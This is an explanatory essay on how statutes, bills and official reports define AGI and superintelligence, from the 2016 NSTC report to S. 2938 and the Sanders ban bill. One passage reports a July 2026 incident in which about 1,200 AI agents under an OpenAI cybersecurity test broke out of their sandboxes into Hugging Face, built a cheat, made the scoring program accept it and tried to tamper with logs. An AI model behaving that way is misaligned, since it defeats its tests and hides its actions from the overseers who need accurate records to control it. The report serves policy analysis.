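# How laws and official reports have tried to define AGI and superintelligence

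## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals people across most or all intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence is AI that exceeds people at those tasks. Both terms came out of research and speculation about thinking machines, and neither had a fixed meaning when lawmakers took it up. Since 2016, legislators, commissions and government agencies have tried to define these ideas, or similar ones, in words that an official or a judge could apply to a particular machine. Some drafters compare the machine with a human being. Others list dangerous abilities, measure the computing used in training, or leave the definition to an agency.

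### The basic terms

George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, distinguishes the range of tasks a system can attempt from how well it performs them, two things people confuse when they talk about AGI. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user put into words.

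"General-purpose AI" means AI usable for many different tasks, at any level of skill. AGI adds the requirement of human-level skill, and superintelligence raises that requirement above the human level. A "frontier model" is a model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a frontier model from three years ago is an ordinary model now. Some laws instead define the term by the amount of computation used in training.

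Usage is much looser than this. Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kolt defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, as AI agents that "can generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". The wording of a definition also changes when people repeat it. Emily Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better, which replaces "most" with "all" and "outperform" with "as well or better". These changes are harmless in a news story, but in a statute they would change which systems count as AGI. A system that outperformed people at nine-tenths of paid work would meet the charter's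 definition but not Forlini's version. A system that only matched people at every kind of paid work would meet Forlini's version but not the charter's.

The word "general" causes a worse confusion, between general purpose AI and AGI. Vincenzo Calderonio's *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses drafts of the EU AI Act under the heading "Artificial general intelligence", but the drafts' term is "general purpose AI system". The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a version covering systems that the provider intends to "perform generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition" and translation. The European Parliament preferred to cover systems that people could adapt to many uses their makers had not specifically had in mind. Calderonio treats both as definitions of AGI and reports that the draft puts AGI on a level with high-risk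 systems.

Neither text mentions human beings or any level of skill. A mediocre translation engine that a firm sells for use in many other products could satisfy the Council's version. Readers who relied on Calderonio's interpretation would think European governments were drafting rules for human-level machines in 2022, when they were drafting rules for versatile software. This mistake is easy to make, and readers can avoid it by checking the definition in the legal text before trusting anyone's name for it.

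### Definitions and operative provisions

Statutes usually gather their definitions in one section. A definition such as "'AGI' means ..." takes effect only through an operative provision, which uses the defined term to impose a duty, a ban or a penalty. Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) bases its argument on this pairing of "this regulation applies to AI" with "AI means ...". The definition settles only which technology a law covers, while the law's scope also includes whom it binds, where, and from when.

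How much a legal definition matters depends on how heavily the operative provision relies on it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined an AI system very broadly, but the substance was in two annexes, one listing technical approaches and the other listing high-risk uses. Schuett calls the term "AI" in that proposal an "empty shell". A law structured this way can work even with a poor definition, because the annexes narrow what it covers. A flat ban on building superintelligence has no such annexes, so its scope depends entirely on the definition.

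A legal definition of advanced AI has to be precise enough for people to determine which systems it covers. A commission's report, for example, might define superintelligence as "AI that exceeds human beings at most intellectual tasks." Readers would know roughly what the chapter concerned, and those who disagreed about a borderline system would lose nothing. But if a law used the same definition and punished knowingly developing superintelligence with up to ten years in prison, an engineer would have to work out before training began whether the finished model would exceed people, which people, and at which tasks. A prosecutor would later have to prove the answer beyond reasonable doubt.

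Under the vagueness doctrine in American constitutional law, a law violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", a 1926 Supreme Court formula that Schuett quotes. American courts apply the doctrine most strictly to criminal penalties. The EU principle of legal certainty similarly requires that people be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". A report doesn't have to meet such a standard, so it can use phrases that would be too vague for a criminal statute.

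### Bills, statutes, orders and reports

A bill binds nobody until the legislature passes it and the president or governor signs it, or the legislature overrides a veto. A bill still pending in the US Congress when the two-year term ends expires. The announcement of a bill has even less legal weight. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, which he described on social media as "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond human control. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he had not yet released the full text, so it was not yet clear whether the bill would define superintelligence the same way.

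A statute binds everyone within its scope, and courts enforce it, but a definition in a statute has no effect unless some provision uses it. In an executive order, the president instructs federal agencies. The order can apply to private companies only through powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, and a later president can revoke it. A commission report makes nonbinding recommendations.

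European documents also differ in legal force. An EU "regulation" is binding law in every member state once the Parliament and the Council have both adopted it. The two definitions that Calderonio compares were negotiating positions and had no legal force.

The weaker documents are still worth studying because later laws and policies can reuse their wording, even when it comes from a failed bill or a forgotten report. Schuett traces the five-part definition of AI in the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 largely to a university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, and notes that the White House used the same definition again in 2020.

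### Schuett's requirements

Schuett used EU and US law to derive six requirements for a legal definition. The examples below come mostly from his discussion of the word "AI".

| Requirement | What the drafter must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out systems that need no regulation, given the law's purpose | "Systems that achieve goals" takes in a program that plays board games |
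| Not under-inclusive | Take in the systems that do need it | The same phrase misses a self-driving car that fails at its goal because it cannot spot pedestrians |
| Precise | Make it clear whether a given system falls inside | "As intelligent as a human" fails, because experts dispute what human intelligence is |
| Understandable | Stay close to ordinary meanings, so that non-experts can apply the words | "Artificial intelligence" looks plain but brings film robots to mind |
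| Practicable | Allow a decision with little effort, from information people normally have | A court cannot stage a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, for every case |
| Flexible | Choose elements that will outlast technical change | Marvin Minsky's 1969 phrase about machines doing what "would require intelligence if done by men" still fits |

Some of these requirements matter more than others. The rule against over-inclusiveness comes from the principle of proportionality, and precision and understandability come from legal certainty and the vagueness doctrine, so a law that fails any of these three may be void. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice, and a law that fails on flexibility needs amending sooner. The requirements also conflict with one another. Schuett observes that a broader definition of a technical term lasts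 longer but is less precise. He warns that the list is probably incomplete and that scoring a definition against it is subjective.

He judges that existing definitions of AI fail the first three requirements and clearly meet only the flexibility requirement, while it is debatable whether they meet the other two. He recommends that laws avoid using the term "AI" to set their scope and instead define the sources of risk: how a system is made, what people use it for, and what it can do.

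Toward the end of the paper, Schuett tries the same approach on AGI. He considers it rash to define AGI by technical approach, since researchers disagreed about whether current methods could produce it. Defining it by application makes little sense because AGI is distinguished by having no particular application. That leaves capability, and the decisive capability is the generality of the system's intelligence. Schuett doubts that any definition of that generality could meet the requirements, mainly because he expects it to be "highly vague". He suggests that lawmakers instead define capabilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, meaning "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

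Schuett's diagnosis of the problem is stronger than the proposed wording. A program that learns chess by playing thousands of games against itself iteratively improves its own performance, so the wording covers the game-playing systems that Schuett uses as his standard example of over-inclusiveness. It may also miss what he is worried about. Ina Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. A model that helps build its successor is arguably closer to the danger than any chess program, but it may fall outside the definition because it has not improved *its own* performance.

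Schuett finds definitions by capability both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, and he recommends combining several elements in one definition. He gives capability definitions full marks for precision, but he bases that score on yes-or-no abilities, such as whether a machine can move physical objects. Self-improvement comes in degrees, so a definition based on it may be less precise.

One objection is that courts already apply vague words such as "reasonable" and "negligent", and could learn to do the same with "AGI". Schuett answers that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is an extremely vague term, and that judges would face the same problem in defining it. He admits that legal tradition influences the dispute, since lawyers from civil-law countries like his own favour definitions in the statute, while common-law lawyers are more used to definitions that courts develop. His answer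 is stronger when the penalty is prison, because a court clarifies the definition only after somebody has stood trial.

### Four systems to try the definitions on

AGI was still speculative when Schuett wrote. On September 3, 2026, the day of Sanders's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested to reporters that the model might count as AGI. Fried reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. "I think it might be about this model," he said. Forlini quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is firmer than either quotation. Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the release. According to 卜's Chinese-language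 summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he placed most people's threshold for AGI at the previous model, Astra or the next one.

He did not apply a definition when he said so. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (M.G. Siegler, 2026) relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Specialists do not agree either. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI arrived with the language models of several years ago, while Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term, has used Astra and says that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. A court applying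 a definition of AGI today would have an actual product to assess and qualified witnesses on both sides.

The definitions can now be applied to real systems, and four systems show most of the difficulties. One is a leading public model of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures such models by their "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on November 20 that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months,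 and the updated plot, which adds much longer tasks, still shows exponential growth in some abilities.

METR warns against treating a long time horizon as proof of human-level ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standing explanation of the measure, notes that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that most jobs involve other people and results no program can score, and that the human comparison is with a skilled newcomer who lacks background knowledge of the project. An average can also hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an older model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By May 2026 METR was also warning that its existing tasks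 could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The models did worse on the work in the November update that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Whether such a model "equals people across most intellectual tasks" depends on who picks the tasks, which people it is compared with, and how often it has to succeed.

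Google DeepMind's hurricane model poses the opposite problem. It forecasts storms very well but has almost no range, like Musser's pocket calculator. A definition of superintelligence has to require generality to exclude such a model.

A small model trained on a larger one's outputs tests whether a legal definition tracks ability or only size and cost. In this technique, called distillation, the small model learns to imitate a large number of the larger model's answers and gains part of its skill for a fraction of the expense. The practice is common enough that an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company could recover its training costs if rivals built cheaper models this way. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese-language account by 龙, reports that Altman would rather they did not, but that the matter is not among his ten biggest worries and he has always assumed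 good cheap models would exist. Legislators may have more reason to worry, because a law that defines dangerous systems by the computing used to train them could miss a small copy with some of the same dangerous skills.

The hardest case for a legal definition is a large group of AI agents acting together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises (opening of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reproduced by beSpacific, 2026). The Redwood investigator, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), writing under the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment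 that should have kept it apart from the others, but the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

A legal definition has to settle what counts as "the AI system" in an episode like this one. Forlini names two models behind the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. If the definition refers to "a model", each of the two must meet it alone, and what 1,200 copies can do together is irrelevant. If it refers to "a system", a prosecutor could argue that the agents and their message board formed one, and OpenAI could answer that it had built 1,200 separate sandboxes to prevent the agents from forming one. A definition based on what the developer designed or intended would favour OpenAI.

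The question matters in practice because some people in the industry expect superintelligence to consist of a great many models working together. Kolt cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Kolt also points to *How to Count AIs*, a February 2026 paper by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues on how to tell one AI agent from another when assigning liability. If a drafter writes only "an artificial intelligence system", a judge would have to decide whether to count two models, 1,200 agents or a single group.

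## Definitions that compare a machine with a human being

The most direct way to define AGI is to compare a machine with a person, and that comparison is as old as the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, one of Burnell's co-authors at Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book that took Legg's term as its title defined AGI without mentioning people, as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. American officials and legislators, like Gubrud, have defined AGI by comparison with human beings, in four federal documents from 2016 to 2025 that each set a different test.

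### Four American texts

The earliest such definition appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, defined "General AI", or AGI, as a "notional future AI system" whose "apparently intelligent behavior" is "at least as advanced as a person" over "the full range of cognitive tasks". It contrasted this with "Narrow AI", which does specific jobs such as playing strategic games, translating, driving vehicles and recognizing images. The council agreed with private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about super-intelligent General AI "should have little impact on ...".

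In December 2017 Representative John Delaney and six colleagues reused the council's definition in a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) repeats it almost word for word, with the same four examples of narrow AI, but at the end drops "full" and replaces cognitive tasks with "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". The bill would have set up a committee with 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on AGI and narrow AI, and would have let that committee revise the definitions. The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), got no further than the Commerce Committee.

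The bill's two categories, narrow AI and AGI, don't cover every system. A program that translates, writes software and drafts contracts is too versatile to count as narrow AI, but it isn't AGI either if it falls short of a person in social behaviour. Language models fit neither category for years. The omission would have mattered little in practice, since the committee could also study any other matter it considered appropriate.

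The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* set a much higher standard. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. All 12 members approved the report, and its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The report described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that description fits superintelligence rather than AGI. The report also said that AGI is "generally defined" this way, which is doubtful, because the 2016 definition required only the level of "a person" and OpenAI's charter requires only "most economically valuable work".

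The commissioners also did not specify how the government would reach that goal. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would entail, commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch".

*Senate Bill 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate on July 31, 2025, has the least demanding definition of the four. As introduced, it defined AGI as "artificial intelligence-capable systems" that have "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", and it excluded narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains". Under the bill, a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials would have studied possible routes to AGI, rival countries' progress and the military uses, and reported by January 31, 2027. The scheme would have lapsed at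 the end of that year.

| | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | U.S. House of Representatives, 2017 | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | U.S. Senate, S. 2604, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which human | "a person" | "a person" | "human capabilities", then "the sharpest human minds" | "human intelligence" |
| How many tasks | "the full range" | "the range" | "all" domains, then "every task" | "most" |
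| What level | "at least as advanced as" | "at least as advanced as" | "as good as or better than", then "surpass" | "match or exceed" |
| Which tasks | Cognitive | Cognitive, emotional and social | Cognitive, then any task | Cognitive |
| Shown or possible | "exhibits", but also "notional future" | "exhibits", but also "notional future" | "are", then "would surpass" | "potential" |
| Use of the definition | Setting a distant prospect aside | Scope of a committee's advice | Goal of a proposed programme | Scope of a Pentagon study |

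### What each word decides

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices open: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The median adult, the well-educated adult, the specialist and the entire human population all give different thresholds. Researchers who wanted to run a test had to pick one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult", while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The 2016 and 2017 texts use "a person", which could be almost anyone. S. 2604 refers to "human intelligence" rather than to a person, which could mean what one ordinary adult can do or what humanity can do collectively.

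Even if "a person" means the median adult, a machine that reaches that level across the full range of tasks is doing something most adults can't. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and would compare a system's score on each with the range of human scores. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it stays below half unless exactly the same people are above the median on every faculty.

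The commission's "sharpest human minds" are a worse standard for comparison. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their most demanding profile. They note that requiring a system to reach the highest human score would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to measure. Testing one more person might produce a higher score. The commission's final clause, read literally, is also impossible to satisfy, because a machine can't surpass the sharpest human mind on a task that a careful person already does perfectly, such as adding two small numbers or playing noughts and crosses without losing. The machine can only equal that person or be faster, and the clause doesn't mention speed. The wording "match or exceed" avoids this problem.

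Limiting a definition of AGI to "cognitive" tasks can exclude whole classes of work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that such definitions seem to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. A machine that could not move around could therefore still qualify as AGI. That is reasonable if the definition is meant to address the risk of a program loose on the internet, but not if it is meant to address the loss of jobs such as bricklaying. OpenAI's charter instead uses economic value to determine which work counts. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), calls this a value judgement, because economic value depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and "what societies choose to reward".

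The 2017 bill includes emotional and social behaviours, which makes its test broader and much vaguer. An official applying it would not have had to decide whether a machine feels anything, because "exhibits" and "apparently" concern only outward behaviour. But "at least as advanced" requires a scale, and it is hard to rank one person's grief against another's the way ratings rank chess players.

A lawyers' commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, took the phrase "notional future" in the 2017 bill to mean "not happening any time soon" and called the distinction between narrow and general AI "nice but unnecessary". Taken literally, the phrase would prevent any real machine from meeting the definition, because a machine that exists is neither notional nor future. A court would probably treat the phrase as a remark about the state of technology in 2017 and ignore it.

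The word "potential", by contrast, makes the definition too broad. A model might match human intelligence after further training, with better software tools or with more time per question, and S. 2604 doesn't specify which of these counts. The phrase "artificial intelligence-capable systems" broadens the definition further, because a large data centre can run AI and might, with the right program, match human intelligence at most tasks. The Pentagon committee had good reason to look at data centres, and the bill lists infrastructure among its subjects, but a data centre is not itself an AGI.

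None of the four groups of drafters said whether the machine has to set its own goals. Aguilera Briones takes no position on the right answer but considers the omission a defect, because an evaluator can't tell whether a system qualifies if it produces results only when a user prompts it.

### One hundred tasks

Suppose officials have agreed on a list of 100 tasks. A model does better than the median adult on 80 of them, including 30 on which it also does better than the best human expert, and worse than the median adult on the other 20. Whether the model counts as AGI depends on the definition's wording, and applying some definitions requires one more fact about the model.

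| Wording | Tasks in the model's favour | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the median adult at most tasks | 80 of 100 | Yes |
| Exceeds the median adult at all tasks | 80 of 100 | No |
| Exceeds the best expert at most tasks | 30 of 100 | No |
| Matches or exceeds the best expert at most tasks, where the model ties with the expert on another 25 | 55 of 100 | Yes |
| Exceeds the median adult at all cognitive tasks, where the 20 failures are all emotional or social | 80 of 80 | Yes |
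| Has already exceeded the median adult at most tasks, where 40 of its 80 successes need tools nobody has connected yet | 40 of 100 | No |
| Has the potential to exceed the median adult at most tasks, on the same facts | 80 of 100 | Yes |

Comparing the model with a competent specialist in each task, rather than the best one, would give a count between 30 and 80, so the model could pass or fail a test of "most". If the 20 failures are all emotional or social, the model is AGI under the council's 2016 wording but not under the 2017 bill that borrowed it. The model fails under the commission's wording on every set of facts in the table.

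The example makes the definition look easier to apply than it is, because it starts with an agreed list of tasks. Suppose one of the 20 failures is "run a small office". An honest evaluator could split that into keeping the diary, settling quarrels, training new staff, handling complaints and noticing when something has gone wrong. If each of the 20 failures is split into five tasks that the model also fails, the list grows to 180 tasks, and the model beats the median adult on 80 of them, or 44 per cent. The same model now fails a test of "most". An evaluator who wanted it to pass could split the successes instead. Intellectual work has no natural units, so nobody can tell whether a model can do "most tasks" until someone decides what counts as a task.

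Psychology supplies lists of broad abilities, but the lists differ. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues started from a standard theory of 16 broad human abilities, including smell and touch. They dropped six physical or sensory abilities and formed ten domains for machines from the rest. Burnell and colleagues use a different set of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a domain, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware. Burnell and colleagues also include social cognition, which the 16 do not list as an ability of its own. The two groups therefore disagree about whether a system that reasons well but slowly has a cognitive weakness.

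A list also needs a rule for combining the results. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the ordinary average because strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, and proposes a series of averages that penalise imbalance increasingly heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90 per cent, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero. A law that requires success on "most" items is lenient, because a system can fail 49 out of 100 completely and still qualify, while "all" is the strictest possible rule because it allows no failures.

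Aguilera Briones considers the decisive weakness of such definitions to be that whoever makes the claim chooses the tasks. A company that wants to advertise AGI will pick tasks its model does well, but it would have good reason to pick tasks its model fails if the label brought legal duties.

### The four test systems

Whether a leading public model qualifies depends on which of the four texts is applied. Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra can, according to OpenAI, lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D scene of a city and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Because S. 2604 uses the words "most" and "potential", a lawyer would struggle to argue that its definition excludes such a model. Under the 2016 wording, failing a single cognitive task that ordinary people can do is enough to exclude the model. Toby Walsh of the University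 of New South Wales told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The 2017 bill also covers emotional and social behaviour, and the commission's text requires a system to outperform the best human at everything.

In the same article, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Huang could be right under the Senate's definition and Walsh under the council's, so they may not disagree about the machine itself. A test score doesn't settle the matter either. Greg Brockman pointed to Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance, and called the benchmark "saturated". The foundation that runs it saw meaningful progress but declined to call Astra AGI.

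All four texts exclude the hurricane model, which is superhuman at one task. The National Science and Technology Council was thinking of an earlier machine of this kind, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. The 2016, 2017 and 2024 texts exclude such systems through the range requirement alone. S. 2604 also has an express exception for narrow systems, but it depends on what the designers intended, which may be a mistake. Predicting the next word is a specific task, so a developer could argue that its general-purpose assistant falls within the exception. A court would probably reject the argument, but the definition would be safer without the word "designed".

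These definitions work best for a small model copied from a large one. None of them mentions size, cost or method of training, so officials would judge the copy by what it can do. If the large model beats the median adult on 80 of 100 tasks and the copy does so on 60, both meet a definition that requires beating the median adult on most tasks. But somebody has to test every copy, because the large model's result doesn't carry over.

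For the large group of agents, it matters whether a definition is singular or plural. The 2016 and 2017 texts refer to "a" system, while the commission and the Senate bill use "systems", which could mean each one separately or all of them together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They accept the awkward consequence that a model seems to gain intelligence from the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Their approach suits a team of agents that a company has deliberately assembled. It is less helpful for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents' message board was not part of the system OpenAI had built.

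It is also unclear how many people the machine should be compared with. Twelve hundred agents could be compared with one person or with 1,200 people, and the second standard is much harder to meet. The wording "a person" suggests one. On that reading, a group of mediocre agents might qualify as AGI merely by dividing up the work, and a group of mediocre people would pass the same test.

### The case for comparing machines with people

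A comparison with human beings describes the machines people worry about, those that can do what people do and so replace or outwit them. It also doesn't tie the law to any one technique. The council's definition predates large language models, and an official could apply it to Astra today unchanged. The report's covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, but ten years later the president of OpenAI believes his company has done it.

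Aguilera Briones criticises definitions that compare a machine with a human being, but also defends them fairly. If a system does expert work across a wide range of paid mental labour, demanding further proof that it is general can seem like letting metaphysics obscure an obvious fact. Legislators can also argue that voters understand the comparison immediately.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* raises two objections to these definitions. The first is that human thinking isn't really general, so a human being is the wrong measure of generality. A legislature can accept this, because it is concerned with people and doesn't need an abstract theory of intelligence. The second is much more damaging, as the 100 tasks show. It is that a definition is hardly a definition if nobody can measure whether a machine meets it.

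Danger also doesn't increase in step with generality. Fried reports that Astra is the first model to reach the "critical" level of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, Astra isn't AGI under the 2016 wording, despite its hacking ability. A safety law that applied only to systems capable of "the full range of cognitive tasks" would therefore be far too narrow. Lowering the threshold to "most" would help cover Astra, but the law would also cover any safe, versatile assistant that met the threshold.

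These faults were tolerable in the four federal texts, because none of them penalized building AGI or even required anyone to report it. The council described a distant prospect, and the two bills told committees what to study. Those purposes called for a shared vocabulary, which Aguilera Briones distinguishes from a definition that has to determine a verdict. The bill in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) would base a prohibition on a comparable idea.

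The commission came closest to needing a way to decide whether a system was AGI, because it wanted the government to buy one. The definition would not have affected its strongest tool, a "DX Rating" that would give the project national priority, because the rating would have applied to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". But the definition would have mattered for the contracts that Kuiken described, since a company hired to deliver AGI would want to know when it had finished. Under the commission's wording it could never finish, because its machine would have to surpass people at every task, and no machine can surpass a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

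## Definitions written to prevent superintelligence

Two bills in the current Congress define superintelligence because their sponsors want to prevent it, or at least to see it coming. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (now S. 5493) on September 23, 2026, after Sanders had announced it at the start of the month. Both bills keep the comparison with human beings and add conditions about autonomy or danger. Misjudging whether a machine is superintelligent could bring an engineer 20 years in prison under S. 5493, whereas under S. 2938 it would result in a poor report by an official.

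### Hawley and Blumenthal's three traits

S. 2938 defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of" three characteristics. First, the AI lets a device or software "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives. Second, it lets the device or software "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". Third, the device or software can potentially change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

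The autonomy requirement fills a gap that Aguilera Briones noticed in definitions based only on comparison with people, because it excludes a program that does nothing until a user prompts it. But the bill doesn't specify how long a "long stretch" is or what to measure. METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish the same task much faster. A model that does a week of human work in an hour could therefore count as operating for either an hour or a week.

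The self-modification requirement is hedged so heavily that a machine can meet it without ever having changed itself. The machine need only potentially have a capacity that could plausibly get around human control. The sentence ends with "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity", which may be a comment on such machines or a further condition. If it is a condition, then oddly only the first superintelligence could meet it, since only the first could pose an unprecedented risk.

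The bill's definition of AI covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A machine that stopped following its instructions and chose its own goals would arguably fall outside this definition, and so couldn't be superintelligence either. A court would probably avoid this result by looking at the objectives people originally gave the machine.

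None of this could expose a company to a fine, because the bill's duties fall on developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which means one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Such a developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers adjusted during training) if the Secretary requests them. It may not release the system outside its own custody until it complies. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

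S. 2938 assigns duties to developers according to its training threshold of 10^26 operations. Its definition of superintelligence does not affect those duties, so a model with all three traits that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls outside the bill, while a less capable model that took 2 × 10^26 is covered.

The definition of superintelligence only determines what officials must study. The programme must help Congress work out whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, officials must draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The Secretary's plan for permanent oversight, due within 360 days and updated every year, must assess how close the tested systems have come. The definition's vague wording does little harm here, because an official writing that plan could report that a model has two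 of the traits and that staff disagree about the third. The mismatch between the definition and the computing threshold does more harm, because the programme's mandatory testing would miss a superintelligence trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", one of the incidents the programme would study, is much easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether a system is cleverer than people. It includes systems that deviate from their operators' rules, operate beyond the scope the operators intended or subvert oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did all three. The definition is also very broad, since a chatbot that ignores an instruction to keep its answer short "behaves contrary to its instruction".

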